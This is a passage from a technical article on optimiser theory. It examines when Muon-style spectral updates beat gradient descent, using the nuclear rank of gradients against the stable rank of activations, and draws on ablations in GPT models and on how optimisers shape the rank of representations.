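The theorems for fixed inputs require weights that are independent of those inputs. After one step on the training data, the weights depend on that data. Ba and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting the readout on fresh inputs, which are independent of the updated weights.

After training, the weights are no longer a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, even when the inputs are fresh. At a constant learning rate, a Gaussian model corrected for the direction that training adds still predicts the test error for several steps. At a learning rate of order √m, the linear-plus-noise description fails after a single step. Whether these approximations hold therefore depends more on how far each neuron moves than on the number of steps.

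How far neurons move also depends on the scale of the network's output. Without the extra factor of 1/√m that Ba and colleagues put in front of the output, the weights stay close to their starting values throughout training. In a simulation with 512 input dimensions and a target made of two ReLU neurons, the neurons aligned with the target when the factor was present and hardly moved without it. Hanin observed that when the weights stay close to their starting values, the statistics at initialisation govern all of training.

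Longer training can also lower the rank of the weights. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) tracked the first-layer weight matrix on four data sets, in the regime where neurons move far from their starting points. The matrix's effective rank, calculated from squared singular values, fell sharply towards the end of training, giving it a low-rank structure that a random Gaussian matrix lacks.

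### Deriving the optimiser criterion

Gradient descent moves the weights along the negative gradient. A spectral update keeps the gradient's singular directions but gives them all the same singular value, so it moves the weights equally far along each. Muon, which developers now use to train large language models, applies this update to a running average of past gradients, using a few matrix multiplications to make the singular values approximately equal.

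Davis and Drusvyatskiy compare the two on the layer that receives the activations. Let V be that layer's weight matrix, and let the loss be the squared error |VY − T|²/(2n), where T holds the targets and the vertical bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. If G is the gradient, a step U changes the loss by exactly

⟨G, U⟩ + |UY|²/(2n),

where ⟨G, U⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The first term is the gain from moving along the gradient and the second is the cost of moving too far. To choose a step without examining Y in detail, one replaces the cost by an upper bound, and there are two natural ones:

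- |UY| is at most s₁ times the Frobenius norm of U, where s₁ is the largest singular value of Y.
- |UY| is at most the Frobenius norm of Y times the largest singular value of U.

Minimising with the first bound gives gradient descent with step size n/s₁². Its guaranteed decrease in the loss is n|G|²/(2s₁²). Minimising with the second gives the spectral step, whose guaranteed decrease is n|G|∗²/(2E). Here |G|∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of G, and E is the energy of Y. Dividing the second guarantee by the first gives

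(|G|∗²/|G|²) / (E/s₁²).

The denominator is the stable rank of Y. Davis and Drusvyatskiy call the numerator the nuclear rank of the gradient. The nuclear rank is k if the gradient has exactly k nonzero singular values, all equal, and close to 1 if one singular value dominates. The spectral step has the better guarantee when the gradient's nuclear rank exceeds the activations' stable rank.

Gradient descent may reduce the loss by more than its guarantee, so a better guarantee for the spectral step does not always mean a lower loss. But the actual decrease from gradient descent is at most n|G|²/s₁², which is twice its guarantee. If the nuclear rank is at least twice the stable rank, the spectral step therefore reaches a loss at least as low in this model.

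The 100 perpendicular inputs from the section on the mean spike, whose kernel matrix has one eigenvalue of 16.3 and 99 of 0.34, show the size of the effect. Suppose the targets are a rotated copy of the activations and V starts at zero. The first gradient step removes the whole error along the spike but only 2.1 per cent of the error along each other direction, because 0.34/16.3 is 0.021. The remaining gradient has 99 equal singular values, so its nuclear rank is 99. From here a gradient step again removes 2.1 per cent of the error, while a spectral step removes 67 per cent. The ratio of the two is 32, the same as 99 divided by the stable rank of 3.08. At this rate gradient descent needs about 217 steps to shrink the error a hundredfold, and the spectral method needs five. (Targets with equal singular values are the case that suits a spectral step best.)

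The spike slows optimisation because it forces a small step size in all directions. Subtracting the mean lets a single gradient step solve the problem. This fits Holtzman and colleagues' finding that their ReLU networks trained stably only with centring.

For deeper networks, Davis and Drusvyatskiy use a quadratic approximation of the loss to derive the same condition for each weight matrix. The condition compares the nuclear rank of the matrix's gradient with the stable rank of the activations the matrix multiplies. In regression models with a spike in the activations, they prove that the gradient's nuclear rank becomes proportional to the dimension d after a short initial period. It stays nearly that large for on the order of d log d steps, a substantial part of the time gradient descent needs to reach a fixed accuracy.

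### ReLU features and SwiGLU features

Davis and Drusvyatskiy tested the criterion on random-feature regression, in which the first layer stays random and only V learns. The targets came from a random 100 by 100 Gaussian matrix applied to ReLU activations, and the spectral method and gradient descent both started from V = 0. The gradient's nuclear rank stayed above the stable rank along both paths, and the spectral method was much faster. It made more progress than gradient descent even when restarted from points that gradient descent had reached.

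The SwiGLU experiment mentioned in the section on the mean spike used the same set-up. The nuclear rank of the gradient dropped below the stable rank of the activations, and gradient descent reached a far lower loss in far fewer steps than the spectral method. The criterion was therefore correct in a case where the spectral method loses, so it does more than reflect Muon's popularity.

The number of inputs also matters, since the stable rank can't exceed it. In another experiment, a SwiGLU network learned the product of three input coordinates. The spectral method still did well with small batches, which kept the stable rank moderate, but soon lost its advantage as the batches grew.

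### Gated and ungated language models

For language models, Davis and Drusvyatskiy cite an ablation from *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which switched individual weight matrices in a 160-million-parameter GPT model from Adam to Muon. Adam rescales the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. The ungated version of the model has the standard feedforward block with W_up and W_down, and the gated version adds a third matrix, W_gate, whose output multiplies the activations. The table gives the validation loss after 10,000 steps, where lower is better.

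| Matrices trained with Muon | Ungated | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| None (all Adam) | 3.924 | 3.884 |
| W_down only | 3.702 | 3.784 |
| W_up only | 3.717 | 3.792 |
| W_gate only | – | 3.785 |
| Attention values only | 3.830 | 3.748 |
| Attention queries and keys | 3.893 | 3.852 |
| All attention and feedforward matrices | 3.565 | 3.513 |

Changing W_down alone gives 62 per cent of Muon's full gain in the ungated model and 27 per cent in the gated one. Davis and Drusvyatskiy suggest that gating raises the stable rank of the activations that W_down multiplies, which leaves less for a spectral update to improve. They call this a plausible interpretation that needs further tests.

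The rest of the table does not support this explanation. W_up multiplies normalised hidden states in both models, so gating should not affect it in the same way, yet its share of the gain falls just as much, from 58 to 25 per cent. A simpler explanation is that the gain is divided among three matrices in the gated model. Muon's total gain is also slightly larger in that model (0.371 against 0.359).

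Another part of the ablation is more favourable to the stable-rank explanation. Wang and colleagues also started from Muon on the value, output and feedforward matrices and switched one feedforward matrix at a time back to Adam. In the ungated model, switching back W_down raised the loss by 0.092 and W_up by 0.020. In the gated model the order reversed, with increases of 0.037 for W_down and 0.052 for W_up. The explanation would predict this, so the evidence on gating is mixed.

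The attention matrices are harder to explain with the criterion. The query, key and value matrices all multiply the same normalised hidden states, so only their gradients can distinguish them. In the NanoGPT run, the query and key gradients typically had large nuclear ranks and the value gradients more modest ones, so the criterion would favour Muon most on queries and keys. In the ablation, however, those two matrices together gained only 0.03, while the value matrix alone gained 0.09 in the ungated model and 0.14 in the gated one. This is the opposite of the predicted order, although the two experiments used different models.

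Wang and colleagues explain their results differently. They treat the value, output and feedforward matrices as stores of associations, each of which adds a rank-one term to the matrix. Frequent associations dominate the gradient, and equalising the gradient's singular values gives rare associations a larger share of the update. In their experiments on data with a few common classes and many rare ones, both optimisers did well on the common classes and Muon did better on the rare ones. Their explanation doesn't involve the stable rank of the activations.

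### A comparison with gradient descent, not Adam

The criterion compares one-step guarantees for plain gradient descent and an idealised spectral step. In language models, Muon is compared with Adam, which neither guarantee describes, so Davis and Drusvyatskiy present the criterion as a geometric heuristic. A matrix can satisfy it by a wide margin and still gain nothing from Muon if Adam already handles the same difficulty.

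The token embedding matrix may be such a case. In the NanoGPT run, the matrix of token indicators that it multiplies had a stable rank of about 26, while the nuclear rank of the embedding gradient grew from roughly 100 to 400. The spectral guarantee was therefore between about 4 and 15 times as large as that for gradient descent. But replacing the usual Adam-type updates with Muon-style updates for the embeddings changed the loss curves only slightly. Davis and Drusvyatskiy had predicted a milder advantage for the embeddings than for the inner layers, and suggest that a different norm suits the embeddings better.

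A one-step advantage may also not last. The idealised spectral step shrinks with the gradient because its length is proportional to the gradient's nuclear norm. Muon drops this factor, so its steps stay the same size near a minimum unless the learning rate falls. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) trained a two-layer network to recognise handwritten digits. Muon lowered the training loss fastest at first, but after about 400 steps its loss oscillated while Adam's kept falling. Switching from Muon to Adam after 40 steps gave a lower training loss than Adam alone.

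### How the optimiser changes the rank of activations

The activations also depend on the optimiser that trained the network. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained a GPT-2 language model with 124 million parameters and ViT-S, a small image classifier with a transformer architecture. They measured the spread of the hidden states in each layer by the exponential of the entropy of the squared singular values, which gives lower numbers than the effective rank used elsewhere here. Averaged over the 12 layers, the results were:

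| Model | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.1 | – | 16.0 |
| ViT-S | 1.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 |

Muon's advantage was not uniform, since SGD gave a higher value in layers 7 to 10 of ViT-S. Ruan and colleagues did not train GPT-2 with SGD because SGD does not train such models effectively. All these numbers are small compared with the hundreds of dimensions of the hidden states. In ViT-S, the ten strongest directions held 89 per cent of the energy even under Muon, and 96 per cent under Adam. The optimiser changes the rank, but none of the three comes close to an even spread.

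The paper also proves a version of the result for a linear classifier. The classes come in groups, such as breeds within a species. Each input has a component of size a shared with its group and a component of size b of its own. With n classes per group, the outputs separate groups more strongly than they separate classes within a group, by a factor of √(a²n + b²)/b under Muon and 1 + an/b under a simplified Adam. If a = b and there are ten groups of ten classes, the factors are 3.3 and 11, and the entropy measure is about 54 under Muon and 14 under Adam, out of a possible 99. Adam normalises each gradient entry separately, so the many entries that classes in a group share add up to one strong direction, whereas Muon limits the strength of that direction itself.

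Stupariu and Manolache (2026) found the same tendency in networks that classify three-dimensional shapes from sets of points (*How the Optimizer Shapes Learned Solutions in Equivariant Neural Networks*). In a network that respects rotations and reflections, Muon gave higher stable and effective ranks than Adam at every layer, in both the weights and the representations. At the final layer, the effective rank of the representations was about twice as high with Muon. Accuracy was 82.1 per cent with Muon and 76.9 per cent with Adam, but Stupariu and Manolache do not claim that the higher rank caused the improvement.

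If this holds more widely, Muon makes its own criterion harder to satisfy, because a higher stable rank of the activations reduces the guaranteed advantage of a spectral step. The NanoGPT measurements suggest that the effect is limited, since the stable ranks stayed low even though the network was trained with Muon. The gradient side of the criterion seems to change little. In four-layer networks trained with ordinary backpropagation, *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment* (2026) found that the effective rank of the gradients was only 5 to 16 per cent higher under Muon than under AdamW, a common version of Adam, and most of these differences were not statistically significant.
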